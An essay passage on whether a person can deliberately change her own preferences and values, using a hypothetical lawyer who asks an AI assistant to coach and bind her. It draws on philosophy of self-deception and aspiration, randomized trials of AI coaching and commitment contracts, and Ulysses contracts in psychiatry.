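Jones, in *Religious Conversion, Self Deception, and Pascals Wager*, compares two ways a man might try to believe that the earth is flat. He could go to a hypnotist, who would produce the belief without involving his ability to weigh evidence, or he could join the Flat Earth Society, hoping that its evidence will persuade him. Jones counts only the hypnosis as self-deception and places Pascal's method with joining the society. Avoiding self-deception doesn't guarantee a true belief, though, since the society could still persuade him that the earth is flat. Groothuis (2008), in *Wagering Belief*, defends Pascal against the charge of brainwashing by arguing that habit can give a person understanding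 he didn't have before.

Much of this trouble is specific to beliefs, and Maya's case differs. Pruss (2026), in a blog post on the wager, notes that a person who starts living healthily can rationally become more confident that she won't die of heart disease, because her habits lower the risk and she can see the signs. Nothing a person does makes it more likely that God exists. "I enjoy my evenings at home" is like the belief about heart disease. Months of cooking can make it true, and Maya can then believe it on excellent evidence while remembering why she started. "Promotion isn't worth caring about" is closer to the belief about God, since going home early doesn't obviously make it truer. Elster's worry therefore applies more to her values than to her tastes.

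Pascal expected habit to work without attention. In another of the *Pensées*, which Rasmusen reproduces, he writes that custom "persuades the mind without its thinking about the matter". A coach could use the same mechanism on Maya.

### Learning to value what you only half understand

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a way of acquiring a value that doesn't depend on forgetting. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) uses the example of someone learning to appreciate classical music. The beginner can't yet hear what makes the music worth hours of her time, but she knows that her appreciation falls short and wants to improve it. Callard calls this pursuit aspiration, and she calls the beginner's reason for listening proleptic because it anticipates a value the beginner can't yet fully grasp. Part of such a reason makes sense to the person now, such as liking the teacher, and she will understand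 the other part only later.

Callard uses aspiration to challenge internalism, the view that a person's reasons to act must follow, by sound reasoning, from desires she already has. She argues that learning to value something new can't simply be a way of satisfying old values, so the beginner has reasons that internalism can't explain. Critics think real beginners are more ordinary than she suggests. Wolfson, in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's later book *Aspiration*, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Most people who take up music already enjoy some of it, and that enjoyment, along with a few other ordinary desires, may explain why they go further. Likewise, Maya already likes food, sleep and her sister, so she may not need a special kind of reason to go home.

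Whichever side is right about reasons, aspiration eases the by-product problem, because the aspirant focuses on the music rather than on her own appreciation of it. Aspiration suits one half of Maya's wish much better than the other. She can try to see what is good about a long evening with nothing due, but she has no comparable object to study when she tries to lose a value. She would do better to aspire to value something else, such as the part of legal work she enjoys when nobody is counting, and let promotion matter less as that matters more.

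L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that some changes can't be planned this way. Her best-known example is having a child. A person can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one, so she can't work out in advance how well it would satisfy her. Parenthood is also likely to change what she prefers. Someone who now loves late nights may come to love early walks with her baby, and it is unclear whether she should choose by her current preferences or by those she would acquire. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out who they will become, or decline it because they don't want to find out.

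Maya can't know in advance what only one part of her plan would be like. She has had free evenings before and knows roughly what they are like, but she has never lived without ambition. If Paul is right, the assistant can't tell her in January what that would be like for her, however much modeling it does, and reports from lawyers who gave up on partnership would help her as little as parents' reports help people without children.

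Callard's account makes the change look more gradual. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, explains that people who become parents have usually spent a long time imagining it, reading about it and watching other people's children. The decision is one step in that process. According to another review, The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption that a person makes a simple decision to be changed and the transformation then unfolds by itself. "Make me care less, and don't let me back out" is very close to such a decision. To aspire, Maya would have to do the learning herself, with the assistant's help.

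Going gradually gives Maya some of the information Paul says she lacks. She could take herself out of the running for one year and see how it feels by March. This doesn't remove Paul's other difficulty, because the Maya who reviews the experiment will already have changed a little. Another person's judgment might help at that point. According to a passage from Callard in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, at some point it is fitting for another person to tell an aspirant to try harder or to give up, provided that person has both expertise and familiarity with her. The assistant is familiar with Maya's calendar, but it is doubtful that it has any expertise in family dinners, so a friend with three children may be a better judge.

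### Letting a coach keep the aim

Someone who follows Pascal's advice alone has to keep a goal while not thinking about it. A second party can take over part of that task, much as Elster points out that nobody can tickle herself but somebody else easily can. An assistant could book the dinners, count the evenings and decide when to bring the subject up, so that on Thursday night Maya only has to cook the fish. This should help with causal obstacles like the insomniac's. It won't help with conceptual ones, because an evening scheduled for spontaneity isn't spontaneous, even if the assistant did the scheduling.

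The arrangement has a cost. Colburn's objection to covert influence was that it leaves a person with a preference whose real explanation could not survive her knowing it. An argument against the coach can be built from that objection:

1. Some changes that Maya wants, such as ceasing to mind about promotion, don't happen while she is watching for them.
2. A method that produces them must therefore keep the aim out of her mind while it works.
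3. The assistant can do this by keeping the aim itself and giving Maya only the activity.
4. Maya then doesn't know what is changing her, and the change would stop if she did.
5. A preference that depends on such ignorance is the result of covert influence.
6. Her consent in January doesn't alter this, because it explains why she chose the method and not why she holds the preference in June.

If the argument succeeds, an assistant has to choose between methods that work and methods that respect Maya's understanding of herself.

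An example from Elster gives some support to the claim about consent. A reader wants to steal a library book, and someone offers him a pill that will remove the guilt. If guilt were just an unpleasant feeling, taking the pill would be as sensible as taking one to prevent a hangover. Elster thinks most people would feel as guilty about the pill as about the theft. He concludes that a rational person won't want to do in two steps what she wouldn't want to do in one, though she may want to do in two steps what she *can't* do in one. If Maya would object to the assistant misleading her tonight, it is odd for her to arrange in January for it to mislead her in March. But if she can't stop caring just by deciding to, using an indirect method isn't evasive.

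The best reply to the argument is that its fourth step confuses not attending to something with not knowing it. A pianist in the middle of a concert doesn't think about the fingering her teacher drilled into her, and she would stumble if she did. Afterwards she can describe all of it, and nobody would say that the teacher had influenced her covertly. The assistant could tell Maya in January that it will book dinners with friends who aren't lawyers, keep the firm's announcements out of her inbox unless she asks for them, and raise promotion only on the first Sunday of the month. It could also tell her that it expects her to think about promotion less because she will be busy with other things. She agrees, and by Thursday she isn't thinking about the plan. The plan still passes Colburn's test, which depends on what she could accept once she knew about it, not on what she is thinking about at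 dinner.

Knowing the method might still undo its effect, in two ways that look alike at first. If the assistant mentions the plan over dinner, Maya may become self-conscious and enjoy the meal less. By the following week she still knows about the plan but has stopped thinking about it, and her enjoyment has returned. Alternatively, she may learn something that removes her reason for the preference, and then it won't come back unless she forgets what she learned. Only in the second case would she have to forget, like Pascal's convert, to keep the preference. To check its method, a coach would tell her everything, wait a few weeks, and then ask whether she still has the preference.

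Advance disclosure has to be detailed for this to mean much. Maya could agree in January to let the assistant sometimes praise her more warmly than it thinks she deserves, without telling her when. She would know about the method but not which compliments to discount. Her consent would make the praise less of a betrayal, but her new contentment would still rest on compliments she had misread.

Pascal's own advice exposes a gap in the reply. He tells the would-be believer in advance what to do, why, and with what result. But part of the result is that it will deaden his acuteness, and a person whose judgment has been dulled may accept any explanation of how he got his beliefs. A method can therefore be fully disclosed beforehand and still spoil the later check. Disclosure protects Maya only if she can still assess what the assistant tells her, which is one reason to prefer methods that exercise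 her judgment. Similarly, *The Aspiring Agent* (Wincewicz, 2018) argues that economists should see people as continually and consciously trying to refine their own preferences, and should judge nudges, the small changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forbidding anything, on that basis.

Consciously trying to change a preference brings back some of the difficulty the coach was supposed to remove, especially for the half of Maya's request that resembles forgetting. A weekly conversation about why promotion matters less would be open and would exercise her judgment, but it would remind her of promotion every Friday. Talking monthly might be a tolerable compromise. The assistant could also count her evenings at home without asking about them, but it can't find out how much she still minds about promotion without reminding her of it. If Maya insists on methods that still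 work once she knows about them, she may have to settle for a slower or smaller change.

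## Do AI coaches and commitment contracts deliver the change people asked for?

Suppose Maya accepts that the change may be slow and asks whether coaching like this has worked for anyone else. Researchers have run randomized trials of AI advice, AI coaching and commitment devices, arrangements that penalize a later choice or make it impossible. They assign people at random to get the help or join a comparison group, so the help probably explains any large difference between the groups. Most of the AI trials are recent and last a few weeks or months. Economists have tested commitment devices for about twenty years, often with better measurements, such as bank balances and urine tests.

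Maya needs to look at what each trial measured. Leaving work earlier, saying she prefers evenings at home, and caring less about promotion are separate results, and evidence of one doesn't establish the others. She also needs to know whether anyone besides the participants checked the change, because people who have worked to change themselves may be too quick to believe they succeeded.

### Most people say they took the advice

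The best evidence about ordinary chatbots comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. About 95% took part in a follow-up two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose conversations had also produced some suggestions.

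The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions to see what made people follow its advice. Telling it to suggest concrete actions made no reliable difference, and neither did a more safety-oriented prompt. Giving it the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that a system that stores many past conversations would have a larger effect. Maya's assistant can access her calendar and email, so it already has much more information about her than GPT-4o had about these participants.

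People were least likely to follow advice about the problems they rated most severe, but even then 62% said they had done so. The stakes of the advice itself made no clear difference. The participants may have trusted the chatbot too much, as the researchers fear, or they may have received sensible advice about serious problems. We can't tell which from the trial, because the researchers didn't vary how serious the problems were.

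The researchers did not check whether participants had followed the advice, and they acknowledge that participants might misremember or give the answer that sounds better. Following advice is also a loose standard for change. Someone whom the chatbot told to leave the office by half past six could truthfully say they followed the advice after doing so twice. We can also learn little from a single conversation with a 2024 model about the effects of six months of Friday talks with a newer one.

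Luettgau and colleagues also combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse just after the conversation than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may have been about to feel better anyway, or may be more inclined to report improvement.

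This counts against the idea that personal advice from a chatbot makes people happier, but Maya didn't ask to be happier. She might get home by seven, care less about promotion and think the change worth having, even if her well-being score didn't rise. The score helps show whether following the advice did people good, but not whether they changed in the way they wanted.

### Feeling better during the conversation

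Other researchers found, in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), that talking to a chatbot raised people's happiness, at least in the moment. Some participants wrote about an emotional topic as they would in a journal, while others wrote a similar first entry and then discussed it with a chatbot.

Such gains can fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users to one that avoided it. People felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive while using the first, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and their longer-term psychosocial health didn't improve.

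If Maya feels good after each Friday talk, she will probably think the coaching is working, but a warm coach could produce that feeling whether or not she was getting home earlier. Too much agreement may also do other harm. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, cites experiments in which sycophantic advice weakened people's intentions to help others. Maya partly wants more time with her sister, so a coach that always took her side in their arguments could work against that goal.

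### Coaching over several weeks

A few trials have tested something closer to what Maya has in mind. *Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week study in which 54 people used an app that encourages physical activity, some with a language-model coach called Beebo and the rest without one. Those with the coach reported believing more strongly that activity was good for them, enjoying it more, and feeling more compassion toward themselves. The researchers suggest that language models may be more effective at shifting the mindsets that come before lasting changes in behavior.

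Enjoying exercise more is a change in preference, so of these language-model trials, this one comes closest to what Maya wants from her second request. The evidence is weak because the study had few participants, relied on their own ratings and ended after a month. They had also joined a trial of an exercise app, so most of them probably thought exercise was worthwhile before they used Beebo. If so, the coaching helped them enjoy something they already valued, which is more like Maya learning to like cooking than losing interest in promotion.

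*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a larger experiment on choosing a goal. In it, 543 people each used one of five chatbots to set a personal goal, such as running a marathon, learning Python, or getting a promotion. The researchers then rated how specific the goals were, because goal-setting theory favors specific goals. The rating doesn't measure behavior or values. By that standard, "home by seven on four evenings a week" is a good goal and "care less about promotion" is a poor one. A coach built on the theory might therefore keep steering Maya from her second request back to her first, because only the first can be counted.

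*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomized trial of a well-being app with a chatbot called Sunnie at three US institutions. The trial tested whether the app raised students' well-being, kept it from declining, or both. A protective effect is easy to miss without a comparison group, because a student who feels the same after six weeks might have felt worse without the app. Maya could misread her own results in the same way. If she still gets home on three evenings a week during a spring full of trials, the coaching may have helped a lot even though the count hasn't improved.

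### Choosing a personality trait to change

Psychologists tested chatbots as coaches for self-change before today's language models existed. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) set out the plan for a trial of a phone app for people who wanted to change their personality, and Stieger and her co-authors published the results in PNAS in 2021. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, a later study of how such change happens, describes the trial's 1,523 adult participants, who each chose to increase or reduce one of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. About a quarter wanted to be less prone to negative emotion, a quarter more conscientious, and a quarter more outgoing.

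For three months, participants used the chatbot twice a day and received small tasks, feedback and encouragement. The researchers measured them before and after the coaching and again three months later. People who received the coaching reported greater change in their chosen trait than people still waiting to start.

*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a reanalysis of the same trial, points out that having the goal of changing one's personality can itself start the change. People on the waiting list had such goals too, so motivation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. But we can't tell whether the chatbot's techniques mattered or whether any program that required attention twice a day would have worked as well.

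The reanalysis examines whether the narrower parts of a trait, down to single questionnaire items, change along with the overall score. A person's conscientiousness score could rise because she has started answering letters on time, or because she has become orderly, persistent and punctual, which is a much larger change. The later study examines which experiences help change a trait, such as noticing one's strengths, gaining insight, or practicing new behavior.

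*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, a smaller trial from 2025, tested an app combined with scheduled telehealth coaching sessions in 60 people, some with multiple sclerosis and some healthy older adults. People randomly assigned to the program became more conscientious than those on a waiting list, as measured by a personality questionnaire. Their scores rose by 0.93 standard deviations, but that number compares the same people before and after, so it includes any gain that came from expecting to improve. Only 44 participants were left after 12 weeks. Some of the others had dropped out because of illness, and the ones who stayed may have been the ones who were doing well.

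The program first had people identify their values, then set goals and track them. It took those values as given, so it was habit coaching. A trait can also change without any change in values. Conscientiousness, for example, is roughly how reliably someone carries out her plans, whatever they are, so a more conscientious Maya might leave at half past six every day or bill more hours.

### Comparing AI coaches with human ones

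None of these trials compared an AI coach with a human coach, so they can't support the claim that AI coaches are as good. Bachkirova (2024) thinks nobody could yet make such a comparison properly in organizational coaching, which employers buy for their staff. In *Why Coaching Needs Real Intelligence, Not Artificial Intelligence*, she says coaches haven't agreed on who their main client is, what the service is for, how it differs from therapy or consultancy, or how to judge its quality. Developers can claim anything for their products because there is no agreed account of coaching to test the claims against.

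Bachkirova goes further and denies that AI can provide coaching at all. She and her colleague Kemp proposed six essential characteristics of organizational coaching, concluded that an AI system on its own has none of them, and suggested the name "digitally assisted self-coaching" instead. Her complaint about definitions also makes this conclusion harder to defend. If coaches haven't agreed on what coaching is, a critic can reject the six characteristics, and it is no easier to show that human coaches outperform AI than to show that AI matches them.

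Maya doesn't need to settle this, because a chatbot could be worse than a good human coach and still better than what she would do without it. Who pays for the coaching is more relevant to her. An employer that buys coaching has an interest in the result, and Bachkirova thinks that without a human coach, the contract expresses only what matters to the organization. If Maya's law firm supplies her assistant, she has reason to wonder how hard it will try to get her to go home.

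### Contracts for savings, smoking and the gym

Coaching is meant to make a person want to do something, while a commitment device works even if she doesn't want to when the time comes. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested one with a bank in the Philippines. Customers could open an account that restricted withdrawals until a date or amount they had chosen. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. After a year, average balances had increased by 81 percentage points for those offered the account relative to the comparison group.

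In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account in which to deposit money for six months. Smokers got the money back if a urine test then showed no trace of nicotine; otherwise it went to charity. Those offered the account, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the comparison group. The researchers disclose that two of them had ties to stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts.

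John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a stricter savings account in the Philippines than the earlier study there had. Customers agreed to make regular deposits toward a goal such as school fees or a house repair. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged a penalty, which they had set themselves and which went to charity. John offered this account to a random half of 913 people, an account like the one in the earlier study to a quarter, and no commitment account to the rest. She lost people at several stages and had savings records for 748 of them, but the losses were about even across the groups.

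In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 members of a US gym. They asked each member to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if the member visited the gym at least a set number of times in four weeks. The conditional payment could never be larger, so the main reason to choose it would be to pressure oneself to go.

The table shows how many people accepted each commitment and how many of them kept it. The first two studies' figures for keeping the contract come from John's review of earlier work.

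| Study | What people agreed to | Accepted | Kept to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | No withdrawals before a chosen date or amount | 28% | 10% of those who chose an amount reached it within a year |
| Giné and colleagues | Lose the deposit unless a test at six months shows no nicotine | 11% | 34% |
| John | Make regular deposits or pay a chosen penalty | 27% | 45% |
| Carrera and colleagues | Visit the gym 12 times in four weeks or forgo $80 | 49% | About 65% |

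All four studies measured behavior rather than relying only on what people reported. The banks had records of deposits, the smokers took a urine test, and the gym members swiped a card. The results don't show whether people came to value saving, health or exercise more.

### Success on average and failure for most

These contracts worked on average but failed most of the people who signed the savings and smoking versions. John's regular-deposit account is the clearest example. By the date each person had set for their goal, people offered the account had saved 429 pesos more than the comparison group, which had saved an average of 27. But 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters got little in return because they stopped paying in right after the opening deposit.

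A failed contract may still have been worth trying. Only 11% of the smokers signed up, so if the offer had no effect on anyone else, signing raised a smoker's chance of passing the test by about 27 percentage points. That is a large effect for a habit as hard to break as smoking, even though two-thirds of those who signed failed and lost 277 pesos on average. Giné and colleagues gave surprise tests after a year, when nobody had money at stake, and the difference remained. Maya might similarly hope that six months of enforced evenings will leave her with a routine that lasts after the enforcement stops. But the tests don't show whether the former smokers had stopped wanting cigarettes or had only become better at refusing them.

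John concludes that many of the people who defaulted had probably chosen the wrong contract, with a penalty too small to make them save. Eight in ten had picked the lowest penalty the bank allowed. An illness or a lost job can also make a sensible savings plan impossible, and a person who signs knowing this hasn't made a mistake. But bad luck of that kind should cause defaults throughout the savings period, and most defaults in John's study came at the start. Of 63 people who defaulted, 35 never made a second deposit, while only 10 stopped after making more than five. The emergencies people reported in a later survey were too rare and too spread out to explain this pattern.

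### Why people choose penalties that are too small

John explains the small penalties with a model of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. In the simplest version, which leaves out emergencies, doing the right thing tonight has a cost *c* and a later benefit *b*. A person with present bias counts only a fraction β (beta) of the later benefit, so they do the right thing if β × *b* is at least *c*. Otherwise, they need a penalty of at least *c* − β × *b*. But they choose the penalty in advance, based on the β they expect to have, which they usually overestimate.

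Suppose that when Maya leaves the office on time, she gives up something she values at $70 and gains an evening at home worth $80 to her in the long run. Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55 for their gym members, who believed on average that theirs was 0.84. If Maya is like them, the evening will feel worth only $44 to her at half past six, so she will need a penalty of at least $26 to leave. In January she expects it to feel worth about $67, so she signs a contract with a $3 penalty. She stays late anyway and pays $3 each time, which leaves her slightly worse off than if she had never signed.

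If she knew her real β, she might set the penalty at $26. Or she might decline, because she would have to pay $26 even on nights when a client's emergency kept her at the office. John therefore predicts that people who understand their present bias will be more cautious about signing and will choose bigger penalties when they do sign. John's data partly support this. She asked people how they would ideally divide ten free restaurant meals over two years, and how many they would be tempted to use in the first year. Among people whose other answers showed present bias, those who admitted to little temptation were more likely to open the account. Those who admitted to more temptation chose larger penalties. However, only about a hundred people opened accounts, and a survey question about restaurants is a rough way to measure self-knowledge.

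Maya has told her assistant to refuse if she asks to be released, which is different from fining herself for staying late. Some of the devices in John's review removed the tempting option, so people couldn't fail to follow through. The assistant's refusal could work the same way if it locks her work account at half past six, and then she wouldn't have to worry about setting too small a penalty. But if her forecast is wrong, she will be stuck instead of paying a fine, and whether she may do that to herself is a moral question that these experiments can't answer.

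One of the most successful devices in John's review let data-entry workers agree to lose half a day's earnings if they missed a target they set themselves. They met it 97% of the time. The employer set the penalty, which was large, and the workers chose modest targets. By contrast, only 20% of people who placed commercial bets on losing weight won. Maya would do better to promise three evenings a week with a large penalty than five with a small one.

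### Forecasts, records and saying yes

The gym members gave the clearest evidence of how badly people predict their own behavior. On average, they expected to go 11.5 times in the next four weeks without payment, but those who received no payment went 7.2 times. Members had averaged 6.9 visits in the four weeks before the study, so past attendance was a much better predictor than their own forecasts, at least for the group as a whole.

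Carrera and colleagues tried to correct these forecasts. They first showed people a graph of their own visits over the past twenty weeks, which had no effect. They then had people estimate their weekly average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered people's forecasts, though they remained too high, and fewer people chose the contract. An assistant with access to Maya's calendar could do the same before agreeing to enforce a commitment. It could ask her to work out how many evenings she got home by seven last month, and tell her that most people expect to improve on their record and don't, which may lead her to promise less.

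People may also choose a contract without wanting help with self-control. Carrera and colleagues offered the same people $80 if they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, though nobody who wants help with self-control has a reason to sign both. Few of them failed the attention checks, so carelessness probably doesn't explain it. The researchers think some people misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may say yes to whatever they are offered.

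Even a few such mistakes can make a contract look popular. If 5% of people really want one and one choice in ten is a mistake, 14% will sign, and about two-thirds of those who sign won't have wanted it. Maya's assistant could run the same check on her by offering, in a different week, to protect her evenings at the office from interruptions. If she accepted that as well, it should probably wait before binding her to anything.

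People who asked for the gym contract weren't noticeably more responsive to it, either. Carrera and colleagues gave some participants the 12-visit contract at random, whether or not they had chosen it. It added an average of 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and 4 for those who hadn't. They estimate that the people who signed for 8, 12 and 16 visits were worse off by about $8, $19 and $11 respectively, and that paying everyone a small amount per visit would have been more efficient. Some of this may be specific to these contracts, which give no further incentive to someone who has fallen too far behind to reach the target, whereas a payment per visit still rewards the next one. The researchers caution that their results may not hold for other behavior or other contracts.

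People may also get better at choosing contracts with practice. Carrera and colleagues cite the data-entry study, in which workers' choice of contract matched their real problems with self-control only after they had worked under the contracts for a while. In John's study, two-thirds of the customers who completed their savings plan signed up for another round, by then knowing what the plan was like. A two-week contract would give Maya some of this experience before she signed for six months.

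### When the earlier self changes her mind

These studies count a broken contract as a failure, but a person may break one because she no longer wants what she signed up for. John's model uses a single probability for giving up for good reason, which covers both lost income and a change of mind. John's bank records show who stopped depositing, but not who had changed their minds about what they were saving for. Carrera and colleagues likewise estimate losses by the person's long-run preferences. That is reasonable for gym visits, since someone who skips one usually still thinks exercise is good for her. It is less reasonable for ambition. If Maya spends an evening in March preparing a case, she may be giving in to a craving, or she may have remembered why she wanted to be a partner.

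None of the trials described here tested value coaching. In the AI trials, participants reported the advice they had followed, their mood or well-being, their enjoyment of exercise, or their personality traits. The contract trials measured whether participants could save money, stop smoking or go to the gym. Nobody asked people who still thought promotion was worth caring about to care less about it, and then checked months later whether they did. The trials therefore offer Maya some evidence for her first request but almost none for her second.

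Researchers could run such a trial, but the results would be hard to interpret. They could recruit lawyers who ask to care less about promotion and make half of them wait for the coaching. They could measure the change by what the lawyers do when a promotion round opens and by what friends notice, since people's reports about their own values are easy to sway. They would need to stop the coaching some weeks before the last interview so that the coach wasn't still influencing the answers. Asking the lawyers whether they were glad of the change would be less useful because, like Maya in June, they would probably approve of whichever change the coaching had produced. The researchers could test this by also coaching a group who wanted to care *more* about promotion and seeing whether both groups were glad.

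## When may an earlier self bind a later one?

The Philippine savers who opened a restricted account couldn't withdraw their money early just by asking, and few people would say the bank wronged them. Maya asked for something similar, with more at stake, when she told her assistant in January to refuse if she later asked to be released. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed people like her, who want to rule out a later change of mind.

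Normally a person's latest decision about her own life replaces her earlier ones. If Maya orders fish and then asks for soup instead, the waiter doesn't hold her to the fish. Anyone who defends a Ulysses contract has to explain why the earlier decision should take priority. Most explanations come from psychiatry, where doctors have to decide whether to treat patients who now refuse treatment they asked for when they were well.

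### Ropes, locks and resolutions

In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. In the lines that Schelling (1980) quotes, she tells him to plug his companions' ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have them tie him to the mast. If he begs to be freed, they must tie him tighter. Ulysses follows her advice. When he hears the song, he begs to be freed, but the crew rows on.

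In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster treated the story as a model of how people cope with weakness of will. A perfectly rational man wouldn't have needed the rope, and a man wholly at the mercy of his desires wouldn't have arranged for it. Elster set five conditions for binding oneself:

1. A person makes one decision in order to make another, later decision more likely. A smoker who deliberately leaves her cigarettes at home binds herself, but one who forgets them doesn't.
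2. If she changes the options she will have later, the new set must not include all the old ones. Saving money only adds options, so it doesn't count.
3. Her decision must set up "some causal process in the external world". Resolving to try harder doesn't count.
4. She must find it easier to bind herself now than she would have found it to do the right thing later without being bound.
5. She must do something, and not merely refrain from doing something.

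Maya's resolution to leave on time fails the third condition, since nothing outside her head has changed. Having the assistant draft her handover notes fails the second, because it makes it easier to leave early without making it harder to stay late. Locking her work account at half past six meets all five conditions.

Elster also described milder strategies. A smoker can tell her friends that she has quit, so that she can still smoke but will hear sarcastic comments if she does. She can also try to change the desire itself. Elster thought that changing the rewards and changing the desire were the most useful strategies in everyday life, and that they often worked best together, because the rewards keep a person acting in the new way until it comes naturally. Maya's two requests, with a penalty or a lock added, come close to this combination.

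Elster later revised his account, distinguishing people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use (preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, 2000). In his chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the reasons are passion, preference change and time-inconsistency, which covers problems like the gym members' present bias. The devices are removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, and staying ignorant of them. Maya might be guarding against panic before a trial, against giving tonight's work too much weight, or against the return of her ambition. Guarding against her ambition is the hardest to justify, because a person whose preferences have changed may not be making a mistake.

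Elster also changed his mind about constitutions, which he had come close to describing as a society's way of binding itself. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He still thought individuals could bind themselves, because one part of a person can plan for the whole, whereas no group in a society has a built-in claim to speak for everyone. This helps Maya only if in January she was planning for her whole life. If she was acting on a passing mood, she was more like a founding generation imposing its tastes on the next.

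### Directives for psychiatric crises

The most developed real practice is the self-binding directive, in which a person with an episodic mental illness writes down, while she is well, how she wants doctors to treat her if she falls ill again and refuses treatment. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) borrows the example of Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. Her medication works well and has few side effects, but every so often she decides she has been well long enough to stop taking it. She becomes distrustful, then paranoid, then disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest her and someone takes her to an emergency room. Doctors stabilize her, she returns to work, and some time later it happens again.

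Doctors have the least trouble with patients who have clearly lost the capacity to decide, because treating them doesn't override a competent refusal. Standing and Lawlor focus on an earlier stage, which they call spiralling. Lucy's priorities and moods have begun to change, and prompt treatment might prevent a relapse. But she can still understand and remember what doctors tell her, reason about it and communicate a decision. A capacity test examines these abilities, so she often passes, and doctors then have to respect her refusal. A directive that takes effect only after she fails the test will come too late to prevent the relapse.

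Few countries have legislated for these directives. In the Netherlands, the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since 2020, lets a patient draw one up with her responsible clinician while she has capacity. She states the circumstances in which she wants compulsory care, but a court must still authorize it. Standing and Lawlor propose stricter safeguards than most informal agreements would include, and Maya's instruction lacks nearly all of them.

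| | Standing and Lawlor's proposal | Maya's January instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sign | A patient with a severe, treatable episodic illness, who is well, asks for it herself, and has relapsed before | A healthy lawyer in a quiet week |
| What she may agree to | Treatment she has already tried and found effective | Coaching she has never tried |
| What triggers it | Warning signs she has listed in advance | Any request to be released |
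| Who judges | A psychiatrist who knows her, and a third party | The assistant |
| How long it binds | A time limit on treatment, with frequent reviews of the directive | No limit |
| How she can cancel | At any time, if she is competent and not spiralling | She can't |

They would also have a medical-legal body approve each directive. Following a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, they would let the patient specify when doctors should set it aside, such as when enforcing it would require more physical restraint than she is willing to accept.

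Patients seem to want something like self-binding directives. The charity SANE surveyed 108 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Almost seven in ten had relapsed at least once, and 93% of those worried about relapsing again. In a UK survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, about four in five of the people with bipolar disorder who explained their view supported self-binding directives, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Standing and Lawlor cite interviews by Gremmen and colleagues, who found that writing a self-binding contract made patients more confident about coping with a future crisis. People who volunteer to answer questions about directives may like them more than other patients do. Patients' support also comes from experience of being ill, which most people who want to work less don't have.

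### Why the earlier decision might count for more

Standing and Lawlor's first argument is that competence comes in degrees, as a guitarist's does. A patient can be competent enough to refuse treatment today but less competent than when she signed her directive. Doctors could compare her competence at the two times, or they could keep a single threshold and set it higher for a patient whose history led her to sign a careful directive.

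Maya probably does judge worse at the end of a fourteen-hour day than she did in a quiet week in January, so the argument has some force in her case. But the same comparison can favor her later self, because by June she has had months of evenings at home and knows what they are like, whereas in January she was partly guessing. If the more competent decision should prevail, one she makes in June after a good night's sleep should usually override the January one.

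In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) imagines a Ulysses whose situation is very close to Maya's. On his way home from his office in Troy to Ithaca, where Penelope is waiting with dinner, he will pass a bar called the Sirens, and his friends will call him in. He expects that he will still be rational when they call, but will prefer the bar. Elster would have him take another route home. Verbeek thinks this misses something, because the detour would keep Ulysses out of the bar without explaining why he *should* stay out. He thinks Ulysses's own decision to go home should also give him some reason to go.

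Verbeek uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning to explain how an earlier self could bind a later one. People don't have the time or information to think everything through when they act, so they settle some questions in advance and reopen them only if they learn something new. Ulysses may reasonably decide before he reaches the bar, because he doesn't trust himself to compare Penelope and the Sirens fairly while his friends are shouting. He may be wrong to distrust himself, and the bar may be the better choice, but the risk of a last-minute mistake is a reason to decide early.

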